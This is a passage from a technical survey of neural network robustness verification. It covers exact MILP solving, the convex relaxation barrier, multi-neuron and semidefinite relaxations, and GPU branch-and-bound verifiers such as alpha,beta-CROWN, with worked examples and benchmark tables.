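Before it answers "unknown", the verifier can run the real network on the input where the linear program reaches 0.75. At that input, x = 0.5, the network returns 0.5. This is a real counterexample to the claim y < 0.4, so the verifier can answer "violated". For y < 0.6, the counterexample is spurious, and the answer remains "unknown". The verifier NEVER already ran its network on suspicious points in 2010. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar check, running the network on the input where the lower bound is smallest.

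An attack tries more points. If PGD starts between 0 and 0.5, the gradient leads it up to an output of 0.5. If it starts below 0, the output is flat, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. A random start falls in this flat part half the time, so the chance that ten random starts all fail is one in 1,024. Ten starts will almost certainly refute the false claim, but no number of starts can prove the true one.

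### How undecided images turned out

Finding out how many undecided inputs are robust requires deciding them with an exact method. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) did this for several digit classifiers in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

Tjeng and colleagues' verifier uses the exact encoding with one binary variable per unstable ReLU, and most of its speed comes from the lower and upper limits, l and u, on each ReLU's input. It first computes these limits with interval arithmetic. It then solves linear programs to tighten them only for neurons whose input could still be positive or negative, because tighter limits on a stable neuron would not simplify the problem. On a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, about 121 were unstable for a typical image, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When the researchers replaced l and u with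 −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average rose to 4,598 seconds.

For five combinations of network and ε, the verifier decided all 10,000 MNIST test images. Tjeng and colleagues also list how many errors PGD found and how many images the best earlier relaxation could not certify. Subtracting the first count from the second gives the number of images that neither method had decided, and the verifier's results show how many of those had adversarial examples. The convolutional networks in the table all have the same design, and each was trained for its own ε with Wong and Kolter's bounds.

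| Network | Undecided | Robust | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ε = 0.1 | 171 | 144 | 27 |
| Fully connected, adversarially trained, ε = 0.1 | 638 | 567 | 71 |
| Convolutional, ε = 0.2 | 796 | 682 | 114 |
| Convolutional, ε = 0.3 | 1,233 | 924 | 309 |
| Convolutional, ε = 0.4 | 2,327 | 1,351 | 976 |

Of the 5,165 undecided images, 3,668 (71%) were robust, and even a perfect attack would have left them undecided. But the vulnerable share of undecided images ranged from one in nine on the fully connected network to two in five at ε = 0.4, so a developer can't safely treat "unknown" as "probably robust".

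The attack also became less reliable as ε grew. Of the vulnerable images that the convolutional networks classified correctly, PGD missed 11% at ε = 0.1 and 43% at ε = 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues found that it mostly misses images whose nearest misclassified input is almost ε away. They reason that such an image probably has few misclassified inputs within ε, so PGD seldom reaches one from a random starting point. They point out that someone could make a vulnerable network look robust under PGD by training it so that nearly all its counterexamples lie at a distance close to ε.

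Undecided images can also reverse a comparison of defences, one of the uses for which researchers had accepted incomplete verifiers. At ε = 0.3, Wong and Kolter's bounds failed to certify 35.0% of images for the small convolutional network and 42.0% for a larger one, so the small network looked more robust. The exact solver found an error rate of 25.8% for the small network and between 24.1% and 24.2% for the larger one. The larger network was therefore slightly more robust, but its bounds were looser.

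The five combinations in the table are a favourable sample because they are the ones the exact solver could finish. On a network with the same convolutional design but trained adversarially, about 546 ReLUs were unstable per image. The solver reached its 20-minute limit on 3% of the images, so it could only narrow the error rate to between 4.2% and 7.2%. The corresponding network trained on bounds had an error rate of 4.4%, so even exact solving didn't establish which of the two was more robust.

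On another network, with 500 hidden neurons, the solver timed out on 1,645 images. Tjeng and colleagues noticed that many of this network's weights were close to zero. They set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero, and rescaled the rest. Timeouts fell to 323 images, while the error rate on unchanged images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. Tiny weights that contributed little to the network's predictions may therefore have caused some of the timeouts.

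### The convex relaxation barrier

Better bounds might recover some of the missing proofs. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) investigated how tight the existing approach could make the bounds. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's method all use single-neuron relaxations, which enclose each ReLU separately. The triangle is the tightest such enclosure, so none of these methods can give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses triangles and the tightest limits on every neuron that such programs can compute.

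Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLUs and most other common functions, this limit also applies to verifiers that work with a dual of the exact problem instead of a dual of the relaxed one. Those verifiers had seemed to avoid the limit, but the two duals have the same optimum. Salman and colleagues call the shared limit the *convex relaxation barrier*.

To measure how much the barrier matters in practice, which the theorem doesn't show, Salman and colleagues had to compute the best single-neuron bound. For each image, they solved two linear programs per hidden neuron, for its lower and upper limits, and then one more for each rival class. The experiments took more than 22 years of CPU time on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

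The next table gives some of their results for MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver, by Tjeng and colleagues, had a limit of one hour per image. Where it ran out of time, it gives only a range for the true error rate.

| Training and ε | Errors found by PGD | Exact error rate | Not certified by the best linear program | Not certified by Wong and Kolter's bounds |
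|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.2% | 4.2% to 5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bounds, 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bounds, 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

On the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the best linear program closed less than a fifth of the gap between the fast bounds and the attack. For at least 27% of the test images, the exact solver proved robustness but no single-neuron relaxation could. Faster processors or a better choice of slopes would close only a small part of the gap on such a network.

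For the networks trained on Wong and Kolter's bounds, the best linear program missed only 2.8% of images at ε = 0.1 and 0.3% at ε = 0.3. The barrier therefore has little effect on networks trained to suit it. However, the network trained for ε = 0.3 misclassified 39% of the unchanged images.

Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest ε they could certify, using ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack succeeded at distances 1.5 to 5 times as large as the best certified ones. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. A better attack might have narrowed this gap by finding closer misclassified inputs.

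### Bounding several neurons together

A single-neuron relaxation gives each ReLU its own range of inputs and loses much of the connection between neurons in the same layer. In the one-input network, call the two ReLU outputs z₁ and z₂. The triangles allow z₁ = 0.75 and z₂ = 0 at x = 0.5. As x goes from −1 to 1, the true values of (x, z₁, z₂) follow a path of three straight pieces, and z₁ − z₂ is 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 at its four corners. Every point in the smallest convex shape around this path is a mixture of the corners, so the whole shape satisfies

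z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0.5.

Adding this constraint to the linear program lowers the bound from 0.75 to 0.5, which proves y < 0.6. No single-neuron relaxation can include it, because it involves two ReLUs at once.

Singh and colleagues introduced the first multi-neuron relaxation, k-ReLU, in 2019 and used it in a verifier called kPoly. The relaxation takes up to k unstable neurons from the same layer and encloses their inputs and outputs in one convex shape. Because k ReLUs can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of phases, the groups must stay small. On a 9 × 200 fully connected network, k-ReLU certified 506 input sets, according to *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021). RefineZono, an earlier verifier, certified 316.

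Computing these convex shapes exactly is also slow. In *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) approximate them instead, which lets their verifier handle functions besides the ReLU. Their largest reported gains over earlier work were proofs for 14% more images on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks.

Grouping ReLUs doesn't help if a layer has only one unstable neuron. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use the maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1 as an example. A network can compute it as

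max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The triangle gives an upper limit of 1.5, although the maximum can't exceed 1. k-ReLU also gives 1.5, because it has no second unstable neuron to add to the group. A verifier can get a tighter limit by relaxing the ReLU together with x₁ and x₂ instead of with their difference alone. Since x₁ is at most 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ gives an upper limit of 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses a similar idea to get past the barrier without grouping ReLUs. Its fast propagation method proved more than the strongest possible single-neuron method.

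Semidefinite relaxations take another route to tighter bounds. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues described a ReLU with input s and output z exactly, using a product:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0.

The last equation forces z to be either 0 or s. The relaxation replaces every product of two values with a new variable. It requires only that the table of these variables be positive semidefinite, as every table of real products is. This can capture connections between neurons in the same layer.

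However, the semidefinite relaxation doesn't always help. In the one-input network, it still allows x to be 0.5 while the variable for x² equals 1, so the first ReLU can return 0.75 and the bound doesn't change. Salman and colleagues note that semidefinite relaxations are tighter than triangle relaxations for some networks and looser for others. They also didn't see how to extend semidefinite relaxations beyond the ReLU, for example to max-pooling.

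Each pair of neurons adds a variable, so a network with 500 neurons has about 125,000 variables and one with 4,804 has more than 11 million. The extra computation can help on small networks. An earlier semidefinite method by Raghunathan's group certified 372 of the 1,645 images on which the exact solver had timed out for the 500-neuron network. That network had been trained on the same semidefinite bounds, which probably made them unusually tight. Still, a user with limited time may get more answers from an incomplete verifier than from a complete one.

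Multi-neuron bounds remain slow to compute in 2026. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the extra running time as significant and proposes computing joint bounds only for a small subset of neurons, chosen by a rule of thumb, and ordinary single-neuron bounds for the rest.

### Limits of every convex relaxation

The gains from grouping neurons raise the possibility that a large enough group would make a relaxation complete. Mao and colleagues proved that it would not. One of their examples has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer that computes

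- u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which ReLUs can do exactly. The input (−1, −1) gives u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0, and the input (−1, 1) gives u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 2. A convex shape that contains two points also contains their midpoint, so every convex relaxation of the first layer must include u₁ = u₂ = 1, where the output is 0.

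The real network can't produce this point. If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, they add up to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The true minimum of the output is 1, but a verifier that relaxes one layer at a time can't even prove that the output is positive. This is true however many of the layer's neurons it considers together, because the convex shape itself is the problem.

A verifier could instead use constraints that span several layers. Mao and colleagues show that this approach can also fail. They insert layers that pass their values on unchanged, until no constraint reaches from the first part of the network to the last. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, and any size of error, there is a network on which even the tightest relaxation spanning that fraction is wrong by at least that much. Similar results hold for sigmoid and tanh networks. Mao and colleagues call this the "universal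 convex barrier", and they formalised their proofs in Lean, a program that checks each step.

These are worst-case results about networks constructed to make a relaxation fail. They don't show how often relaxations fail this way on trained networks, and the experiments with kPoly and PRIMA suggest that relaxing larger groups of neurons together still recovers many proofs in practice.

The hardness theorem by Weng and colleagues limits how close to the true distance any fast algorithm can guarantee to come, whether or not it uses a convex relaxation. The limit is a factor of 0.99 ln n, which is about 9 for a network of 10,000 neurons. The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Under the stronger assumption that 3-SAT needs exponential time, Weng and colleagues also rule out some algorithms slower than polynomial. But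 the theorem measures distance as the sum of all changes to the input, so it does not directly cover the largest change to a single pixel, which most verification studies use.

### What certifiable networks can express

Most of these limits apply to verifying a given network, and much more is possible if the developer is free to choose the network. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, as mentioned earlier, that interval-certifiable networks can approximate any continuous function, with interval bounds as close as desired to the function's true range. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to a broad family of other activation functions. In principle, loose bounds don't force a developer to give up accuracy.

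The situation changes if the network must compute the function exactly and its bounds must also be exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) compares the relaxations for piecewise linear functions. With triangles or DeepPoly's lines, such a network exists for every convex function of one variable, but with intervals it does not always exist. With multi-neuron relaxations, a single layer is enough for any piecewise linear function of one variable, such as the worked example here.

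For two variables, single-neuron relaxations fail even on the maximum of two numbers. Mao and colleagues report that the same research showed that no ReLU network that computes this maximum gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation. Baader and colleagues' theorem still holds because it allows a small error, which a larger network can reduce.

Multi-neuron relaxations don't have this restriction. Mao and colleagues proved that every piecewise linear function has some network whose bounds are exact under the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation. They take any network for the function and add layers at the end that cut off values outside the function's true range. This removes the false outputs that the relaxation let through without changing any real output.

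Building the extra layers, however, requires already knowing the exact minimum and maximum of the output, which the verifier was supposed to find. The theorem therefore gives a developer no practical way to resolve an "unknown". Baader and colleagues' theorem doesn't help with a finished network either.

Mao and colleagues conclude that a complete verifier should use convex relaxations only as a subroutine, for example to bound the smaller problems created by splitting a network into cases.

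## Recovering completeness through branch-and-bound, 2018 to 2026

By the time Mao and colleagues gave this advice in 2024, most leading complete verifiers already followed it. They used branch-and-bound, which computes fast bounds and, if these are too loose, splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. When the fast method returns "unknown", the verifier splits again instead of stopping.

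The one-input network from the earlier sections needs only one split. It computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between −1 and 1. Separate triangles gave an upper limit of 0.75, which left both y < 0.6 (true) and y < 0.4 (false) undecided. Splitting at x = 0 gives two cases:

- If x is at most 0, both ReLUs are inactive, so y = 0.
- If x is at least 0, the first ReLU is active and returns x. The second is still unstable, with an input between −0.5 and 0.5. Its lower line with slope 1 is x − 0.5, so y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

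The larger of the two limits is 0.5, which proves y < 0.6. The second case remains undecided for the claim y < 0.4, but the verifier can refute that claim by running the network at x = 0.5, as before.

The slope still matters after the split, because with a slope of 0 the limit in the second case would be 1 and the verifier would have to split again. CROWN's rule gives a slope of 1 here, and DeepPoly's gives 0.

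### Reluplex and Planet in one framework

Operations researchers have used branch-and-bound for integer programming since 1960. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, describes Reluplex and Planet as special cases of it. It first adds the required condition to the network as one more layer, so that the property holds if the smallest possible output is positive. (The worked example looks for a maximum, which is the same problem with the signs reversed.) The verifier then repeats four steps:

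1. *Bound*: compute a lower limit on the output in each open case.
2. *Prune*: discard every case whose lower limit is positive, since it can't contain a counterexample.
3. *Attack*: look for an input with a negative output in the remaining cases. If there is one, stop and answer "violated".
4. *Split*: choose an open case and divide it into smaller ones.

If no open cases remain, the property holds.

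Reluplex's repairs serve as the attack, and it splits on a ReLU once that ReLU reaches the limit of five repairs. Planet has no separate attack, so it can report a counterexample only after it has chosen a phase for every ReLU. Both tools use a relaxation for the bounding step.

Once the parts were separate, Bunel and his co-authors could change them one at a time. Planet builds its relaxation only once, for the whole input set, but they rebuilt it for every case because a split narrows the limits on other neurons and so makes their triangles smaller. Rebuilding it made a large difference even with Planet's way of splitting and the same kind of relaxation.

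Reluplex decided 79% of 188 properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks within two hours, while the best new version decided 98% within one hour. The new version reached 79% in about a hundredth of the time Reluplex took.

On a sample of 20 properties, the new version spent an average of 1.8 seconds per case, compared with 0.3 seconds for Reluplex and 0.0015 seconds for Planet. It still outperformed both because its tighter bounds and better choice of splits left far fewer cases to check. Later researchers took the opposite approach, checking many more cases with much less work on each.

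Bunel and his co-authors left verifiers that may answer "unknown" out of their comparison, but they used Wong and Kolter's fast bounds to choose splits. For each possible split, the program computed fast bounds on the resulting cases, then picked the split that raised the lower bound most. This reduced the number of cases by about a factor of ten. Loose bounds could do little harm here, because a bad split slows the search but cannot make a proof wrong.

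### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can split the range of an input or the phase of a neuron. ReluVal, which Shiqi Wang and others published in 2018, splits inputs. It bounds the network's outputs with a form of interval arithmetic that tracks how values depend on the inputs. If the bounds are too loose, it cuts the range of one input in half. Each half is also a box of allowed inputs, so the same bounding method works on it.

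Input splitting suits the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, so halving every input's range once gives 32 boxes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and halving all their ranges would give about 10⁹²⁵ boxes. Halving only a few would hardly tighten the bounds, because each pixel usually has little influence on the output. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes input splitting as unable to scale to such images.

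Splitting a neuron means taking an unstable ReLU and treating it as active in one case and inactive in the other, as Reluplex and Planet do. The number of possible cases then depends on the number of unstable neurons, not on the number of inputs.

A drawback of neuron splits is that the resulting cases are usually not boxes. Each case contains only the inputs that give the chosen neuron the right sign, and a bounding method that ignores this restriction will include inputs from other cases. In the worked example, splitting the first ReLU cuts the input range at 0, and splitting the second cuts it at 0.5. A neuron split is rarely such a simple cut in a network with many inputs and layers.

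### Fast bounds on a GPU

Early branch-and-bound verifiers usually bounded cases one at a time, solving a linear program for each with a general-purpose solver that ran on ordinary processors. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can perform for hundreds of cases at once. But its bounds were generally considered too loose for a complete verifier when the slopes were chosen by a rule of thumb.

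Xu and colleagues tightened the bounds by optimising the slopes. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the program can choose freely within that range. It starts with the slopes given by the usual rule, computes the bound and its gradient with respect to every slope, and adjusts the slopes to improve the bound. It takes 100 such steps for the original problem and up to 10 for each new case. Researchers now call this method α-CROWN. In the worked example, it would find the best slope, 0.5.

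If the limits on the hidden neurons are fixed, the best slopes can only match the linear program's bounds. But the slopes in early layers also affect the limits on later neurons, and tighter limits make the later triangles smaller. A linear program can't adjust those limits as it runs, because the problem would no longer be linear. Xu and colleagues found that their bounds soon became tighter than those of a linear program built from unoptimised limits. This doesn't exceed the convex relaxation barrier, which is defined using the tightest limits for every neuron.

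They tested their verifier on three CIFAR-10 networks with between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs. Each problem was to determine whether any allowed change to an image could make the network score one particular wrong class above the correct one. There were three baselines: BaBSR, which uses linear programs and a simple rule for choosing which neurons to split; GNN-online, a version in which a trained neural network chooses the splits; and another GPU verifier, based on Lagrangian decomposition. The table gives the average time per problem and the share of problems that reached the one-hour limit.

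| Problems | BaBSR | GNN-online | Lagrangian decomposition | Fast and Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 523 s, 0% | 207 s, 0% | 16 s, 0% | 12 s, 0% |
| Base network, medium | 1,335 s, 0% | 638 s, 0.4% | 52 s, 0.4% | 42 s, 0% |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 s, 35.2% | 1,255 s, 15.6% | 628 s, 13.4% | 634 s, 13.0% |
| Wide network | 3,326 s, 50.3% | 1,642 s, 19.0% | 511 s, 11.4% | 375 s, 8.5% |
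| Deep network | 2,855 s, 54.0% | 1,845 s, 18.4% | 230 s, 4.4% | 82 s, 1.6% |

On the hard problems, the new verifier went through an average of 96,755 cases, compared with 1,843 for BaBSR. It was still more than four times as fast, because it spent about 7 milliseconds on each case and BaBSR about 1.6 seconds. Its speed advantage over the other GPU verifier was much smaller and disappeared on the hard problems.

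A further test measured the two improvements separately and together. Optimising the slopes without processing cases in batches was 2 to 10 times as fast as BaBSR, and doing both was 4.5 to 44 times as fast. Batching without optimising the slopes was slightly slower than BaBSR because the bounds were too loose to settle many cases, so faster hardware alone would not have produced the speedup.

### Why impossible cases matter

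The fast bounds created a problem that the linear programs did not have. When the verifier splits a ReLU, bound propagation replaces it with the linear function for its phase, but it still bounds the output over the whole original input set. In the worked example, splitting both ReLUs gives these four cases:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Formula for y | Upper limit over the whole range | True maximum in the case |
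|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active | Active | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Active | Inactive | x | 1 | 0.5 |
| Inactive | Active | 0.5 − x | 1.5 | No such input |

The last case is impossible, because x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5. The verifier doesn't detect this and computes a limit of 1.5 at x = −1. It therefore can't prove that y < 0.6, and it has no neurons left to split.

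Xu and colleagues used a similar example to prove that branch-and-bound with these bounds is incomplete. Their network subtracts ReLU(x) from an identical copy, so its output is always 0. If the verifier treats one copy as active and the other as inactive, it computes a lower bound of −1 and fails to prove that the output is never negative.

The remedy was to use a linear program only for the cases that remained. A linear program can include the split constraints, and if they contradict each other, it has no solution and the verifier can discard the case. In the experiments, the verifier called the linear programming solver only after 12,000 open cases had accumulated. Whenever the solver settled one, the verifier also tried the larger case it had been split from, since settling that one would remove all the cases below it.

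Xu and colleagues state that the search is complete if linear programs detect every impossible case. The third row of the table suggests that detecting them is not quite enough, because the case in that row is possible but its computed limit of 1 still leaves the claim undecided. Their program avoids this problem by also using the linear program to bound the remaining cases, which here gives the correct limit of 0.5.

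### Split constraints as multipliers

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) built the split constraints into bound propagation. In each case, every split gives a quantity that can't be negative. The verifier multiplies that quantity by a number β ≥ 0 and adds the product to its upper bound. The bound remains valid because the added amount is never negative within the case. The added amount can be negative elsewhere, so a good choice of β can lower the bound's maximum over the whole input range.

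In the third case of the table, y = x and the second ReLU is inactive, so 0.5 − x can't be negative. This gives

y ≤ x + β(0.5 − x).

With β = 0, the constraint has no effect and the limit is 1. With β = 1, the x terms cancel and the limit is 0.5, which is exact.

The same method settles the impossible case, where y = 0.5 − x and the second ReLU is active, so x − 0.5 can't be negative. Adding x − 0.5 to y with β = 1 gives an upper limit of 0, which proves y < 0.6. If the verifier also adds the first ReLU's constraint and keeps raising both multipliers, it can make the limit arbitrarily low. No real output could meet every such limit, so the case must be empty.

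For a neuron in a deeper layer, the verifier adds the product when its backward pass reaches that layer, then continues to the inputs. It optimises the multipliers by gradient steps, as it does the slopes. If it stops too early, the bound is looser than necessary but still sound. Wang and colleagues showed that this optimisation, which runs on a GPU, is equivalent to a linear program with the split constraints.

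In reported tests on a standard set of CIFAR-10 problems, the method was up to a thousand times as fast as branch-and-bound with linear programs. It was also faster than the other GPU-based complete verifiers tested and reached the time limit less often. Combined with optimised slopes, the method became the verifier α,β-CROWN.

Wang and colleagues also tested stopping the search early. The lowest lower limit among the open cases is a valid lower limit for the whole problem, so the verifier can report it at any time. When stopped early, their program certified more images than SDP-FO, a verifier based on semidefinite relaxations, in about a thousandth of the time. The program is a complete verifier if it runs without a time limit and a strong incomplete one if it is stopped after a few minutes.

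### Cutting planes

A general mixed-integer solver can easily solve some problems on which GPU verifiers time out, sometimes without any splits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, attribute this to cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove false behaviours from a relaxation without removing any real ones.

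One example is the constraint z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0.5 on the two ReLU outputs of the worked example, which proved y < 0.6 in the previous section without a split. Cutting planes can also involve the binary variables that select each ReLU's phase in the exact encoding. The second ReLU is active only if the first one is, so

δ₂ ≤ δ₁,

where δ is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. This constraint rules out the impossible case in the table before the verifier ever reaches it.

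Earlier bound propagation methods couldn't use cutting planes, which are constraints that may connect neurons in distant layers. Zhang and colleagues gave each cutting plane its own multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits, and called the method GCP-CROWN. They ran a mixed-integer solver on the CPU, with the solver's own splitting turned off, to generate the constraints while the GPU bounded and split cases in parallel.

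GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes to bound propagation, was the first verifier to solve every problem in the standard oval20 benchmark, and it took less than five seconds per problem on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many problems as the best tool in the 2021 verification competition. The oval21 comparison is between two whole tools, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the cutting planes.

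Ferrari and colleagues had taken a related approach in MN-BaB, which uses multi-neuron relaxations to bound the cases in its search. Zhang and colleagues call such relaxations a limited form of cutting planes, because each one connects only a few neurons in the same or neighbouring layers. The gain from MN-BaB is hard to determine from the available comparison. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) lists MN-BaB as verifying 19 problems on the oval22 benchmark, two more than the verifier VeriNet. β-CROWN verified 20, but in a later test on different hardware.

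BICCOS, which appeared in 2024, derives cutting planes from the search. When the verifier has proved that a case contains no counterexample, it adds a constraint that excludes that combination of phases from the rest of the search. For example, if it has ruled out a counterexample with the first ReLU inactive and the second active, the constraint is again δ₂ ≤ δ₁. Planet had similarly recorded contradictory combinations of phases in 2017. Unlike an ordinary cutting plane, such a constraint may remove real behaviours of the network, but only ones that the verifier has already proved are not counterexamples.

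According to Zhou and colleagues, β-CROWN alone verified 20 of the 30 oval22 problems, while GCP-CROWN and BICCOS each verified 25. BICCOS averaged 32 seconds per verified problem and GCP-CROWN averaged 64. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the verified share was 71.0% with β-CROWN, 71.5% with GCP-CROWN and 76.0% with BICCOS, against an upper bound of 76.5%.

### Updating the neuron limits

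Bunel and his co-authors had gained much of their speed by recomputing the limits on every neuron after each split. β-CROWN can optimise these limits in principle, but a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs, so GPU verifiers mostly computed the limits once at the start and kept them.

In the worked example, suppose the verifier splits the second ReLU first and considers the case where it is inactive, so x is at most 0.5. If the first ReLU keeps its old input limits of −1 and 1, its upper line is 0.5x + 0.5. Even with the best multiplier for the split, the upper limit of y is 0.75, so the split does not lower the limit in this case. If the verifier lowers the first ReLU's upper input limit to 0.5, its upper line becomes (x + 1)/3, and the upper limit of y drops to 0.5.

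Zhou and colleagues found two fast ways to make such updates. Bound propagation has already produced a linear formula in the network's inputs for each neuron, so the verifier can turn a split on any neuron into a linear constraint on the inputs. One method, *relaxed clipping*, computes the smallest box that contains all inputs a constraint allows, then re-evaluates the stored formulas on that box. In one example with several thousand hidden neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full new pass.

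*Complete clipping* uses the constraints directly to tighten the bounds on selected neurons. With one constraint, the verifier needs only one multiplier, which it can find exactly by sorting candidate values. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations.

A verifier that splits inputs can also discard the part of a box where a bound has already proved the claim. In the worked example, the parallel-line bound was y ≤ 0.25x + 0.625, which proves y < 0.6 only for x below −0.1. On the remaining inputs, from −0.1 to 1, bound propagation with the best slope gives a limit of about 0.55, which proves the claim without any split.

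Complete clipping reduced the number of cases on all three input-splitting benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues tested. The number fell from 7.2 million to 1.5 million on ACAS Xu and from 142 million to 5.3 million on a set of control problems. On the third benchmark, which uses networks from computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of cases. But it took 2,846 seconds in total, compared with 1,166 seconds for the relaxed version, so tighter bounds can take more time than they save.

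The number of solved problems hardly changed on these three benchmarks, because α,β-CROWN had already solved nearly all of them. The gains were larger on image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons. The next table gives the number of problems verified in runs on the same hardware. The last column is an upper limit on how many any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify with β-CROWN | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | Upper limit |
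|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

Cutting planes helped most on oval22, and clipping helped more on CIFAR-100. Combining them worked better than either method alone on all three benchmarks, so they seem to correct partly different weaknesses in the bounds.

### Choosing which neuron to split

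The number of cases also depends heavily on the order of the splits. BaBSR, the most widely used rule, quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would improve the bound. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses these estimates to choose a shortlist, then tries each split on it and computes the resulting bounds.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, object that such rules ignore where the proof failed. Their method takes the input at which the linear bound is worst. If that input is a spurious counterexample, the method looks for the neurons whose relaxation is least accurate there.

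Li and colleagues illustrate their splitting rule with two equally weighted neurons, one with an input between −2 and 18 and the other with an input between −4 and 4. If the spurious counterexample gives the first neuron an input of 8 and the second an input of 0, the first neuron's upper line is 1 above the true ReLU output and the second's is 2 above. Splitting the second neuron therefore removes the larger error. A rule based on width would split the first, because its range is much wider. Li and colleagues report smaller searches and shorter times than with established rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10. NEVER had also refined its approximation after spurious counterexamples, but without choosing particular neurons.

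Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look further ahead than FSB. For each neuron on a shortlist, their method tries the split and then a second split in each of the two resulting cases. In the version for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, it counts how many other neurons become stable. If the split stabilises a neurons in one case and b in the other, its score is

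ab/(a + b + 1).

Balanced splits score higher. A split that stabilises 9 neurons in one case and 1 in the other scores about 0.8, while one that stabilises 5 in each scores about 2.3. An unbalanced split tends to leave one case nearly as hard as the original problem.

The trial splits take time, so the method uses them only near the start of the search, where a poor choice affects the most cases. Lookahead increased Marabou's time from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds on one easy problem but reduced it from 538 to 66 seconds on a hard one.

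Davis and colleagues report that lookahead solved up to 57% more problems, but this figure comes from a single benchmark. On that benchmark, Marabou with BaBSR solved 30 of 235 problems without lookahead and 47 with it, while other lookahead settings solved as few as 36. In eight comparisons on MNIST networks, the effect ranged from 3 fewer solved problems to 11 more, out of 500. In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, lookahead solved only two more problems across six networks, but it made proofs that required a search 15% to 24% faster.

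A trial split can also reveal facts that remain useful if the verifier chooses to split a different neuron. If another neuron's input is positive in both cases of the trial split, it is positive throughout the original case, so the verifier can treat that neuron as active from then on. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, develop a method that keeps deriving such facts during the search. They report that it improves both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, with up to 34% more properties proved.

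### What splitting cannot guarantee

Even with these methods, a network with n unstable neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases. The largest reduction by Zhou and colleagues, from 142 million cases to 5.3 million, is a factor of 27. If every additional unstable neuron doubled the number of cases, five more neurons would cancel out this reduction. On real networks the number usually grows more slowly, because tighter bounds settle most cases early.

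The number of splits also depends on the property's margin. In the worked example, y < 0.76 needs no split, but y < 0.6 needs one. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* reports that on larger networks, too, properties that hold or fail by a small margin are much harder to decide.

Complete verifiers can get through very large searches. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on a network that controls a simulated drone, with a property covering a large range of physical states. The verifier did not finish within three days without clipping, but with complete clipping it proved the property in about 22 hours, after bounding 1.1 billion cases. A version with a larger range of states took 29 hours.

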